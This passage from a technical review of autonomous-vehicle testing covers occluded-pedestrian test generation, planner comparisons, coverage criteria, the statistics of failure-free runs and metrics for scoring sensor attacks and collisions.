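| Pedestrian | 130,140 | 22.6% | 90.5% | 96.6% |
| Cyclist | 81,468 | 16.5% | 93.7% | 95.5% |
| Vehicle | 234,366 | 13.4% | 43.3% | 90.1% |

The accuracy comes mainly from the backward construction. A simpler version that uses preset speed plans instead of the learned model is on time even more often, in 99.9% of valid pedestrian tests. The learned model makes pedestrian movement more natural and produces more valid tests with cyclists and vehicles.

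Ma and colleagues also adapted five existing tools that search for dangerous motion. On 2,624 vehicle requests, OnCue matched the requested window in 92.8% of cases, and the best of the other tools did so in 42.1%. This comparison favours OnCue because none of the other tools accepts a requested time and because the researchers chose only requests that OnCue had already fulfilled. Over all 6,054 requests with a workable start, OnCue matched 40.2% and the best of the others matched 27.3%.

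The vehicle row of the table amounts to 13,572 valid tests from 33,648 recordings. When Ma and colleagues replayed the same recordings with the reference car, they found only three suitable conflicts with hidden road users of any kind. Their windows were 4.0, 4.7 and 6.7 seconds, which would hardly have challenged a car at town speeds. Recorded traffic alone therefore can't supply this kind of test.

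One recording can produce several tests with different contact points and windows, so the 13,572 tests are less varied than if each came from its own recording. In one part of the dataset, 2,624 valid vehicle tests came from 446 recordings. Inserted vehicles can also overlap other road users, because recorded drivers can't make way for a vehicle that wasn't there. In the same part of the dataset, 36.9% of inserted vehicles did so before reaching the reference car. When Ma and colleagues repeated their planner comparisons without the affected tests, the trends for pedestrians and cyclists held, but too few vehicle tests remained to check some of the vehicle results.

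### Could the car have avoided it?

A collision in one of these tests may result from a planning error, or the obstacle may have appeared too late for anyone to avoid it. The stopping condition from the first section is a quick way to tell which, but it ignores steering. OnCue instead searches a library of 1,316 avoidance manoeuvres and simulates each with limits on braking, steering and grip. These limits come partly from a model of how people take evasive action in near crashes.

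The software first tries a core set of 288 manoeuvres. Of these, 104 combine immediate speed changes with swerves or lane changes, 84 delay the sideways movement by half a second, 52 brake and then speed up again, and 48 turn the steering wheel directly. If none of them is safe after exposure, the software tries the other 1,028, which are finer variations on immediate and delayed manoeuvres. A manoeuvre is safe if the car stays on the road and within its physical limits, avoids the target and doesn't cause a collision with anyone else.

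The software runs the search from two starting times. The first is exposure. The second is the moment at which the car would have seen the target if the object hiding it had been transparent. The result gives each test one of three labels:

| Label | Safe manoeuvre after exposure? | Safe manoeuvre with earlier sight? | Tests in the set of 644 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Yes | Not needed for the label | 484 |
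| Anticipatory | None found | Yes | 145 |
| Unresolved | None found | None found | 15 |

A fourth outcome, "Not judged", covers cases in which the recording is too short or something else prevents a fair search.

The "reactive" label is generous because the search uses the exact future motion of the target and all other road users, and it starts its manoeuvre at the instant of exposure. When Ma and colleagues delayed the response by 0.3 seconds, a safe manoeuvre remained in 412 of the 484 tests. At 0.5 seconds, one remained in 378. For a car with half a second of delay, the library therefore contains no safe manoeuvre in more than a fifth of the tests that OnCue classes as avoidable after exposure. A tester should apply the delay of the system under test before calling such a collision a failure to react.

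Whether a test is labelled "Anticipatory" depends heavily on the reference car's speed. When the researchers lowered the car's target speed by 20%, only 54% of the pedestrian tests and 47% of the cyclist tests with this label kept it. Nearly all the others became Reactive. Drivers on a real road can't see through the van, but they can slow down before reaching it, and this result suggests that a fairly modest reduction in speed would often be enough.

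The labels also reveal a weakness in an earlier method of selecting tests. That method keeps a scene if the planner crashes when the obstacle is hidden but not when it is visible throughout, and assumes that the hiding place caused the crash. Ma and colleagues applied this rule to 515 candidates and kept 56. In 35 of those, the hiding place contributed to the crash, but the reference car could still have avoided it after the obstacle came into view.

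### When more time leads to more collisions

To test how planners use extra warning, Ma and colleagues built three versions of each of 291 situations, with windows of 1, 2 and 3 seconds. The place, the surrounding traffic and the contact point stayed the same. Each planner's results include only the situations it completed on schedule at all three windows, so the number of situations differs between planners. All the tests used timetables.

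| Hidden road user | PDM-Closed: collisions at 1 s | PDM-Closed: collisions at 3 s | LatentDriver: collisions at 1 s | LatentDriver: collisions at 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 66.7% | 18.2% | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Cyclist | 59.1% | 5.5% | 66.0% | 82.1% |
| Vehicle | 92.1% | 0% | 76.2% | 93.7% |

PDM-Closed behaves as one would hope when the window lengthens from 1 second to 3, but LatentDriver gets worse, apparently because many of its successes at 1 second weren't reactions. The obstacle follows a fixed schedule, so a car can avoid it without reacting by arriving either early or late. In 29 cyclist situations, LatentDriver avoided the collision at 1 second but not at 3. In the 1-second versions, it was typically about a second ahead of the reference car, so it had probably passed the contact point before the cyclist got there. In the 3-second versions, its median peak braking was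 zero.

One planner that Chen and colleagues tested had no collisions with pedestrians who rushed out. But it drove nearly the same path no matter when the pedestrian appeared, so it seems to have learned a path that avoids them rather than how to react to them. It collided in 27.5% of runs overall.

LatentDriver's input may also be part of the problem. The input includes only objects within an 80 by 20 m area around the car, so a cyclist approaching from the side can be visible but missing from the data. That would explain why making the hiding objects transparent didn't change LatentDriver's collision rate in the Anticipatory tests.

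The comparison doesn't completely isolate warning time, because a cyclist who covers the same distance in 1 second instead of 3 must also ride faster. The PDM-Closed results are for a modified version with stronger emergency braking. The original version collided in 49.8% of Reactive tests, compared with 29.8% for the modified one.

Ma and colleagues then trained LatentDriver with the safe manoeuvres from their library. Its collision rate in 484 Reactive tests was 23.7%, compared with 78.4% for a version trained only on ordinary recordings. Some of this improvement came from slower driving. The car set off the trigger late or not at all in 28.6% of runs, up from 11.1%. Slowing the ordinary version until it covered the same distance as the retrained one produced 57% of the reduction in collision rate.

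In recorded traffic without inserted obstacles, the newly trained planner often slowed or stopped where the ordinary planner did not. Replayed vehicles behind it couldn't brake and ran into it. Tests in which an obstacle always appears suddenly can evidently teach a planner to brake too much.

### What changes when the car has to see for itself

None of these results measures perception. OnCue draws five lines from the reference car's sensor to the target, one to its centre and four to its corners, and treats the target as visible if at least one is clear. The planner then receives the target as a complete object, even if a real camera would show only a shoulder. This bypasses the detector, as adding a ghost to the object list does, so a system could pass every test and still hit the child because its detector didn't recognise her until she was fully in the open.

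OnCue also only approximates the hiding places. Apart from recorded vehicles, it treats almost everything away from roads, crossings and the paths of traffic as opaque, so an open lawn may block the view as completely as a house.

A simulation that includes perception has to render sensor data. A game-engine simulator such as CARLA calculates what a virtual camera and LiDAR would record from the ego vehicle's current position, and the driving software has to find the obstacle in that data. *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah, 2026) describes an emergency braking system trained this way for a pedestrian crossing with an obstructed view. The system receives greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels. If the camera had a 90° field of view, a pedestrian half a metre wide would cover about three pixels at 20 m,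 and her head only about one. OnCue would report the same pedestrian as a complete object at her exact position.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses rendered scenes to test how driving software handles obstacles it has never encountered. The benchmark has 200 short routes in CARLA, arranged in pairs with the same location and traffic. One route in each pair uses a standard CARLA scene, and the other makes a specific change to it. In one of the 17 types of change, a pedestrian emerges from behind an unfamiliar object, which tests whether the software has learned to expect people only in certain places. The researchers don't report a separate result for this type, and they vary the object rather than the time available to react.

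The test covered seven learned driving models, five of which use only cameras. Success rates fell by 22.8% on average from the standard routes to the changed ones. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and LiDAR, dropped from 78.5% to 61.1%.

The individual failures are more useful than the averages because they show whether perception or planning failed. In one scene, an unfamiliar obstacle was clearly visible in the LiDAR data, but TransFuser++ didn't put a box around it and drove into it. In another, it correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed. A test like OnCue, which gives objects directly to the planner, could find only the planning failure in the second scene.

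But better perception wouldn't prevent every failure. PlanT 2.0 receives exact object positions from the simulator, and its success rate still fell from 85% to 58%. It avoided every construction site until the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign. It then failed every time, apparently because it had learned to react to cones rather than to a blocked lane.

To check that their routes could be completed, Gerstenecker and colleagues wrote a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal data. It succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes. This check serves a similar purpose to OnCue's library of manoeuvres, but it shows only that one driver could succeed and doesn't measure how much time was left after exposure.

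Rendering can also introduce errors. The detector in the earlier study of redundant LiDARs found fewer than 5% of simulated pedestrians even without an attack, so a detector may miss a child in a rendered scene because the child is poorly simulated. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over to real roads.

Neural sensor simulators are meant to narrow this gap. They build a three-dimensional model of a street from recordings of a real drive, then render what the sensors would have recorded from slightly different positions, for example if the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the original car did. Gerstenecker and colleagues cite HUGSIM and NeuroNCAP as examples, both designed for closed-loop tests, but object that existing simulators of this kind offer too few unusual scenes and don't isolate the cause of a failure.

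Hidden obstacles are particularly hard to simulate this way. The original car's sensors never recorded the pavement behind the parked van, so the software has to fill the gap. The child has to come from a separate model, with light and shadows that match the scene. If she stands out from the background, the detector may find her sooner than a real child. One way to check is to reconstruct a street in which a real pedestrian stepped out, replace her with an inserted one, and compare how long the detector takes to find each.

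A team could usefully combine the two approaches by taking the exposure times from OnCue, rendering the same scenes and measuring how long after exposure the system first detects the child. The measured delay could then replace the assumed 0.3 or 0.5 seconds in the search for safe manoeuvres.

### Fifteen runs on a closed road

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a scene of this kind in a simulator and then on a real vehicle. Their tool, ScenGE, uses a language model to generate a threat, such as a pedestrian who emerges from behind a parked truck. It then adds ten other vehicles and changes the paths of four of them so that they crowd the ego vehicle and block its view of the pedestrian. On average, three learned driving agents crashed in 82.0% of the resulting simulated runs.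 Unlike OnCue, ScenGE doesn't set the time of exposure, and the researchers don't report how many of the crashes were avoidable.

For the physical trial, the researchers arranged a similar scene on a closed road and repeated it 15 times. The vehicle reacted too late to the pedestrian in 11 runs (73.3%). In another 15 runs, the vehicle turned left across the path of an accelerating scooter and failed to change course in nine. The researchers had limited the vehicle's speed for safety, which should have made both tests easier.

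With only 15 runs, the true rate of late reactions could be anywhere between about 48% and 89% (a 95% Wilson interval). The interval assumes the runs were independent, but they all repeated one layout with one vehicle. It therefore applies only to how often the vehicle would react late in this scene, and not to scenes with other hidden pedestrians.

Liu and colleagues don't identify the vehicle, citing commercial confidentiality, so readers can't tell whether it was a current robotaxi, a research prototype or a car with basic driver assistance. They also don't give its speed, the reaction window or the limit beyond which a reaction counted as late. Eleven late reactions out of 15 might be the best any vehicle could do if the window was 0.8 seconds, but would be a serious failure if it was 3 seconds. A late reaction doesn't necessarily lead to a collision, and they don't report how many collisions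 there were.

The paper calls the trial "definitive, physical-world evidence" that its scenarios identify physical risks. The trial does show that at least one real vehicle repeatedly has trouble with a scene like the simulated one. To judge whether the vehicle should have done better, another team would need to record when the pedestrian came into view, when the software first detected her and when the brakes began to act. It would also need runs with the same pedestrian but no truck, to show how much of the delay came from the obstructed view.

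## How much of the range of cases testing can cover

The closed-road trial with the truck repeated one scene 15 times, while a simulator can run hundreds of different scenes overnight. In either case, a tester who reports a coverage percentage has to state what it is a percentage of. *SafePlanner* (2026) reports tests that covered 83.63% of the functions in Apollo's planning software. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, covered about 80% of 216 kinds of starting situation. *SimFusion* (2026) reports average coverage of 94% for a method that searches for failures, but this figure measures how varied the discovered failures were, so it doesn't show how much of the input range the tests reached.

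### Four denominators

Code coverage is the share of a program's parts that ran during the tests. Suppose the software brakes if an object is within 20 m and its confidence score exceeds 0.5. Full decision coverage takes two tests, one in which the car brakes and one in which it doesn't. A stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), also requires showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests here: a near object with a high score, a near object with a low score and a distant object with a high score. Statement coverage means that every instruction has run at least once. According to *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), ISO 26262 requires statement coverage at its lowest integrity level and MC/DC at its highest.

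Code coverage criteria suit a planner better than a detector. A neural network does much the same calculations on a picture of an empty road as on a picture of a child, so processing a single image can run nearly all its code. Even for ordinary code, the percentage covered is hard to interpret. *DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a six-hour test of Autoware. Code coverage soon levelled off at about 32%, but the car kept misbehaving in various ways, including collisions. Much of the code that never ran was for graphics or unused modules. The *SafePlanner* tests covered only 63.22% of the planner's decisions, mainly because the rest involved system errors, failed start-ups and particular settings.

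Full code coverage wouldn't reveal missing code. Hawkins and Alexander give the example of overtaking an unusually wide vehicle. If nobody wrote code for that situation, there is no unexecuted line that would reveal the omission.

ODD coverage is the share of the permitted operating conditions that the tests include. An engineer divides each condition into bins, such as five levels of rain, and counts the bins that contain at least one test. With five levels of rain and five of light, five tests can fill every bin without combining heavy rain with darkness. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) treats a filled bin as necessary but not sufficient for correct behaviour, and warns that spreading tests evenly can put effort in the wrong places. Perception is a particular problem because nobody can list every way a half-hidden child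 might look. Hoss and colleagues conclude from earlier work that perception testing is in general incomplete because engineers can't fully specify what the system has to recognise.

A simulator may also fail to produce what the tester requested. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, deal with simulators that generate traffic scenes with AI models. A request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night may produce a daytime scene with only vehicles. They therefore calculate

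valid coverage = requested bins with at least one valid run / all requested bins

and exclude runs that are implausible, duplicated or spoiled by simulator errors. In their main experiment, 304 of 360 requests produced everything requested and 56 only part of it. (OnCue had a similar problem, since most of its requests had no workable hidden start.) If a tester requests 100 bins, 85 occur and 15 of those contain only simulator errors, valid coverage is 70%.

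Situation coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that the tests have run. Hawkins and Alexander define a situation as a starting state with rules for what can happen next, so the course of events isn't fixed in advance. Combinatorial coverage is the share of all combinations of two, three or more parameter values that appear in at least one test.

| Type | Denominator | What can remain untested at 100% |
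|---|---|---|
| Code | Statements, functions or decisions in the program | Situations for which nobody wrote code, and faults in what a network has learned |
| ODD | Bins of permitted conditions | Combinations of conditions, unless the bins include them |
| Situation | Cells in a defined set of starting situations | Other cases within the same cell, and features missing from the definition |
| Combinatorial | Combinations of a chosen number of parameter values | Larger combinations, and values between the chosen ones |

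### Eight parameters with five values each

Suppose a tester describes the child behind the van with eight parameters: the car's speed, its sideways gap to the van, the van's length, the distance at which the child comes into view, her speed, her height, the light and the rain. With five values for each, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. At the pace of the SimsV experiments (300 runs in eight hours), running them all would take about 434 days.

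Covering every pair of values takes far fewer tests than covering every full combination. Eight parameters with five values each form 28 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 700 value pairs. One test covers 28 of them, so the tester needs at least 700/28 = 25 tests. For triples, there are 56 × 125 = 7,000 combinations and one test covers 56, so the tester needs at least 125 tests.

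Neither minimum is achievable with eight parameters. In a set of exactly 25 tests, each value pair would have to appear exactly once, so no two tests could share more than one value. Each of the 40 values would appear in five tests, so ten pairs of tests would share it. That requires 400 different pairs of tests, but 25 tests form only 300. Covering every value pair therefore takes at least 26 tests, and the same reasoning gives at least 130 for triples. Engineers call such test sets covering arrays. At the SimsV pace, 130 runs would take about three and a half hours.

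A pairwise test set will trigger a failure that happens whenever it is dark and the child is short, whatever the other six values are. If the failure also requires heavy rain, the set may miss it, because any three parameters have 125 combinations of values and a set of 30 tests can contain at most 30 of them. A set that covers all triples would trigger this failure but could miss one that also depends on a fourth factor.

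Failures can also lie between the chosen values. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, with the half-second delay and 8 m/s² braking used earlier, and the child reaches its path 1.1 seconds after coming into view. The tester tries five distances, from 5 to 65 m:

| Distance at which the child comes into view | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 m | The car has passed before she reaches its path |
| 20 m | The car stops about 1 m short |
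| 35, 50 and 65 m | The car stops with plenty of room |
| 17 m (not tested) | The car hits her at about 20 km/h |

All five tests pass, so even running all 390,625 combinations might not reveal the failure at 17 m. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a partial remedy, in which testers choose intervals with combinatorial testing and then draw exact values at random within them. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) combines covering arrays with a search for cases that violate a formal requirement. One example requirement is that perception must correctly classify an object within a second of it becoming visible to the LiDAR. A tester could use a stricter version to look for late detection of the child.

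Testers have no accepted rule for how finely to divide each parameter. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work that found no systematic way to determine meaningful coverage with combinatorial methods.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Hawkins and Alexander tested this on a simple simulated car. They put faults into its software, for example by halving the range at which it scanned for road markings. They described each road map by three distances related to the car's destination and divided each distance into six levels, which gave the 216 cells. Their coverage-guided method generated maps at random but ran only those that filled an empty cell. They compared it with a random method that had the same computing time but ran every map it generated.

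| Average over five repetitions | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | About 80% | 36% |
| Seeded faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | About 27% | About 20% |

More than doubling the coverage therefore made little difference. The largest gain was for two faults that affected overtaking. The share of runs that found them was 16 percentage points higher with the guided method, probably because its maps had longer routes. In separate experiments with coverage between 38% and 68%, coverage explained only 17% of the variation in how often runs found a fault.

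The experiment could hardly have shown a large benefit, though, because random testing already found all seven of the faults used. The researchers had created 20 faults and chose the seven that were easiest to trigger. About a third of runs had an accident without any seeded fault, so some apparent detections were false. Hawkins and Alexander acknowledge that harder faults in more mature software would be a better test.

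Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, made a similar comparison in CARLA. A car with one camera met another vehicle at a T-junction, in one of 12 configurations. Eight weather and road parameters had six levels each, which brought the total to about 20 million combinations. Each method had 100 runs. The guided method favoured the levels it had used least, but it counted uses separately for each parameter, so it didn't target combinations of levels.

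Without seeded faults, both methods had 30 failures in 100 runs. The researchers attributed any failures beyond those 30 to the seeded fault:

| Seeded fault | Extra failures, random | Extra failures, coverage-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Car reacts only to detections with at least 95% confidence | 39 | 28 |
| Car ignores vehicles away from the centre of the image | 24 | 21 |
| Car reacts only at very short range | 10 | 7 |

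Random generation did slightly better each time, although differences this small could be due to chance. Tahir and Alexander say the benefit of situation coverage is that it distributes runs more evenly, which makes the failure rate for each junction configuration more reliable. That is a fair point, but an even split still leaves only about eight runs per configuration. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 22% to 78% (95% Wilson interval).

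*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that even 100% coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown, and that finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a car much safer. The paper cites a study of IBM software in which over 60% of faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a thousand of those prevents as many failures as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years. In the paper's mathematical models, neither selected scenarios nor accumulated mileage is always the better way to test, and the models can't determine which would work better for a particular car.

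If the aim is only to find failures, near misses may be a better guide than empty cells. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that many near misses in successful simulations turned into failures after very small changes. But a high number of failures can also be misleading. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 330 generated scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents. Only four of the 52 were distinct, and the others differed from them only in objects that didn't affect the driving.

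Industry practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) also reported no established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient. Cui and colleagues propose stopping when recent runs add little coverage and reveal few new kinds of failure, and the uncertainty in the failure rate is small. The tester still has to choose the thresholds for all three, and a search may stop finding anything new because it is stuck in one region.

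### What a series of passes proves

Suppose a tester makes n independent runs that represent the traffic the car will meet, and none of them fails. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the tester needs this probability to be at most 0.05, which means

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed without a failure |
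|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p takes about 3/p runs without a failure, so showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. For a rate of 1%, that means 299 runs, or 473 if one of them fails. For 0.01%, it means about 30,000 runs, which would take 33 days at the SimsV pace. Even 0.01% may be too high, because a fleet that met a child stepping out from behind a van 1,000 times a day would then fail about once every ten days.

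Independence between tests is hard to achieve. Repeating an identical scene 299 times in a simulator that always gives the same result provides only one observation. A software update can also change the failure rate, so passes with the old version may not count for the new one.

The runs must also include each kind of case as often as it occurs in real traffic, which a coverage-guided set is not designed to do. Suppose a car fails in 5% of encounters at night and never by day, and 20% of real encounters happen at night. Its true failure rate is 1%, but a test set divided equally between day and night would give 2.5%. A set with too few of the cases in which the car fails would give a rate that is too low. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues define the failure rate over scenarios drawn at random from those the car will meet.

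### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

Suppose a car brakes hard for a ghost obstacle in only one of 10,000 combinations of position and timing. A tester who does 299 random runs would miss that combination about 97% of the time, and could then correctly state that fewer than 1% of the combinations cause a failure. But an attacker who discovers the combination can keep using it, and could make the car fail on nearly every attempt.

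Physical limits on the attacker's aim may still protect the car. If the weak spot is 10 cm wide and the attacker can place a ghost only to within 2 m, most attempts will miss it. The tester would then want the highest failure rate an attacker could achieve with the best aim the equipment allows, which still isn't the average over all positions.

A bounded worst-case search supports a narrower claim. For the false wall measured at 60 km/h, a tester could simulate distances from 5 to 60 m in steps of 1 m, durations from 0.1 to 3.6 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, and five different numbers of points. That makes 10,080 runs, or about 11 days at the SimsV pace. If none of them fails, the tester can state that no attack on this list made this version of the software brake too hard in this scene. The claim doesn't require assuming how often attacks occur. It doesn't extend to a wall at 10.5 m unless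 the tester can show that such a small change could not affect the result. This is difficult to show because driving software often brakes when a value crosses a threshold.

With more parameters, the tester can't run every combination and has to use a search algorithm. The worst result it finds may not be the worst possible, so the report should state the search method, the number of runs and the limits placed on the attack. The tester can also plant a few known weaknesses in the software, as in the seeded-fault experiments, and measure how often the search finds them. If the search misses half of the planted weaknesses, its failure to find real ones is only weak evidence that the software has none.

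### Can testers run only the hardest cases?

If a car can stop for a child who appears 20 m ahead, it should also be able to stop for one who appears 40 m ahead. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, use this idea to reduce the number of tests. They calculate the most critical cases that a car could still handle safely and argue that passing these implies passing the less critical ones.

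A 2025 study defines one case as less critical than another if every response that is safe in the more critical case is also safe in the less critical one. Suppose a car is waiting 8 m before the point where its road joins a main road. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it reaches that point after 2.8 seconds at 5.7 m/s and needs another 2 m to stop when braking at 8 m/s². Another vehicle is approaching on the main road at 50 km/h. Ignoring vehicle lengths, the most critical case that still allows a safe merge has the approaching vehicle 39 m away and a stationary one 2 m beyond the junction. The same acceleration would also be safe if both vehicles were farther away.

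The weak point in the argument is that the car might not respond in the same way. Passing the hard case shows that the car chose a safe response there, but it may choose a different and unsafe one in the easier case. Li and colleagues call software that avoids this inconsistency rational. They tested eight open autopilots in simulation, and five of them failed easier cases after passing harder ones:

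| Autopilot | Design | Manoeuvre | Share of test cases with this failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Separate modules | Lane change | 3.9% |
| InterFuser | Learned end to end | Merge | 1.7% |
| InterFuser | Learned end to end | Lane change | 3.8% |
| MILE | Learned end to end | Junction with traffic lights | 7.3% |
| Transfuser | Learned end to end | Merge | 4.2% |
| LMDrive | Learned end to end | Merge | 4.9% |

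All four learned systems failed in this way, but only one of the four modular ones did. The other three aren't necessarily consistent. In the lane-change tests, for example, Autoware never changed lanes, so it had no passes to compare. All eight systems are open autopilots, so the results may not apply to commercial robotaxis.

Similar signs appear in other tests. LMDrive merged in front of a vehicle 35 m away but waited when researchers added a second vehicle 10 m behind the first, which made the merge no more dangerous. In the OnCue tests, the learned planner LatentDriver crashed more often with three seconds of warning than with one.

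Some apparent inconsistencies come from a poor measure of difficulty. In the example with five distances, a child who appears at 5 m looks like the hardest case, but the car passes her without having to react. Li and colleagues exclude cases that a car would pass by keeping its speed. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives a safer ordering, in which less grip never makes a road less demanding. This holds for tyre grip, but a car might do worse on a dry road if its software drives faster there.

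Ghost obstacles are even harder to rank by difficulty. A steady ghost may make a car stop, while a flickering one may make it alternate between braking and accelerating, and neither is clearly the harder test.

It is still sensible to start with the most critical cases, because failing any of them already reveals a problem. The tester should then add randomly chosen easier cases. If the car fails 1.7% of them, the lowest rate in the table, 175 cases give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

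### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, introduced earlier as a way to correct for a search that favours dangerous cases, gives each run the weight

weight = frequency of the case in real traffic / frequency of the case in the tests

and the estimate is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the number of runs. Suppose that one in 1,000 real encounters with pedestrians leaves the car less than 1.5 seconds to react. In 2,000 random runs, a tester would expect only two of these. If they make up half of the runs instead, each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If the car fails in 100 of the 1,000 short-warning runs and in none of the others, the estimated failure rate is

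100 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

The estimated failure rate depends directly on how often short warnings are assumed to occur. If they occur in one of every 200 encounters, the same test results give a failure rate of 0.05%. Such frequencies are hard to measure. The OnCue study found only three suitable conflicts with hidden road users in 33,648 recordings. A count that small gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 8.8 for the expected number, and this fourteenfold range would carry over to the estimated failure rate.

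The ordinary cases also add uncertainty. If 1,000 ordinary runs produce no failures, the tester can conclude only that the failure rate in ordinary cases is below about 0.3%, which is 30 times the estimated total failure rate. Treating the ordinary rate as practically zero means assuming that a car which handles 90% of the hard cases almost never fails an easy one, and five of the eight autopilots give reason to doubt that. Without this assumption, the tester would need about 30,000 failure-free ordinary runs to show that the rate is below 0.01%, which would cancel out the saving.

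## How the tests are scored

The failure rates above treat each run as a clear pass or fail, so the tester has to decide what counts as a failure. A tester can score the same run by how many LiDAR points an attack removed, in how many frames the detector missed the obstacle, how hard the car braked, or whether it hit anything, and these measures often give different results.

### Metrics from the sensor to the collision

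The table follows an error through the vehicle, from the sensor data to the harm.

| Stage | Metric | Formula | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Points removed | Object's points lost / object's points without the attack | % |
| Any stage | Attack success rate | Attempts with the defined effect / all attempts | % of frames, objects or runs |
| Detection | Miss rate | Frames in which the detector missed a visible object / frames in which it was visible | % |
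| Detection | False detections | Detections that match no real object / frames | Number per frame |
| Detection | Detection delay | Time of first detection − time of exposure | s |
| Tracking | Track delay | Time at which the tracker confirms the object − time of exposure | s |
| Tracking | Speed error | Tracked speed − true speed | m/s |
| Vehicle | Minimum distance | Smallest gap between car and obstacle during the run | m |
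| Vehicle | Time to collision | Gap / closing speed | s |
| Vehicle | Unnecessary braking | Runs with hard braking / runs with nothing real to brake for | % |
| Harm | Collision rate | Runs with a collision / all runs | % |
| Harm | Impact speed | Relative speed at first contact | km/h |

An attack success rate should be reported alongside the rate of the same failure without an attack. *ReasonBreak* (2026) describes closed-loop attacks on driving models that reason about a scene before choosing a path. The models drove poorly even without an attack, which made the attacks' effect on how often the cars left the road less clear. Some attacks even seemed to help, because pushing a car off an already unstable path can prevent one failure while causing another.

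Detection delay is undefined for an object that the detector never finds, so the average leaves out missed objects. If a detector finds nine of ten children after 0.2 seconds each and misses the tenth, the average delay is still 0.2 seconds. A tester should report the number of missed objects along with the average.

A tracker can confirm an object promptly and still get its speed wrong. If it estimates speed from two positions 0.1 seconds apart, and the positions are each off by 15 cm in opposite directions, the speed will be off by 3 m/s. An error that large can make a child who is standing still appear to be running.

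Minimum distance and time to collision depend on where the tester measures from. Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with Scenic and VerifAI*, tested Apollo 6.0 in simulation. They required the centres of the ego vehicle and any other road user to stay more than 5 m apart. They also projected both positions forward at constant velocity and solved

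|x(t) − y(t)| = 5 m

for the time t at which the centres would come that close. A run failed if that time fell below 2 seconds.

In one set of Apollo runs with a crossing pedestrian, 54 of 61 broke the distance condition. A run can break this condition without a collision. The centre of a 4.8 m car is 2.4 m behind its front bumper, so a car that stopped 2 m short of the pedestrian would also have failed. In one set of runs where the task was to park between other cars, all 51 broke the condition, as almost any successful parking manoeuvre would.

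To score unnecessary braking, the tester has to choose a threshold, such as the one in the earlier specification, which is 3 m/s² more braking than in the ghost-free run. The duration of the braking also matters. Braking at 8 m/s² for 0.3 seconds slows the car by almost 9 km/h, which a driver close behind will notice.

Collision rates can also hide a change in the denominator. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) defines the collision rate as the share of successfully planned paths that lead to a collision. Its safe driving rate is the share of all scenarios in which the planner produces a collision-free path. In these invented numbers for 100 scenarios, both rates fall under attack, but the lower collision rate looks like an improvement and the lower safe driving rate looks like a decline:

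| | Paths planned | Collisions | Collision rate | Safe driving rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attack | 90 | 9 | 10% | 81% |
| Under attack | 40 | 2 | 5% | 38% |

The attack halves the collision rate because it stops the planner from producing a path in most scenarios. Whether that is safer depends on what the car does without one.

### Five invented runs

The following invented runs show how frame counts relate to collisions. The car travels at 50 km/h towards a stationary obstacle, and its detector processes ten frames a second, starting at exposure. The software treats an obstacle as real after two detections within one second. The brakes act 0.3 seconds later and slow the car at 8 m/s² until it stops.

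| Run | Obstacle first visible at | Frames missed | Detections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 m | 36 of 40 (90%) | At 0.7, 1.3, 2.2 and 3.0 s | Stops 21 m short |
| B | 55 m | 36 of 40 (90%) | At 0, 1.1, 2.2 and 3.3 s | Hits it at 50 km/h |
| C | 20 m | None | In every frame | Stops 2.4 m short |
| D | 20 m | 4 of 17 (24%) | In every frame from 0.4 s | Hits it at 26 km/h |
| E | 20 m | 4 of 22 (18%) | In every frame except from 0.5 to 0.8 s | Stops 2.4 m short |

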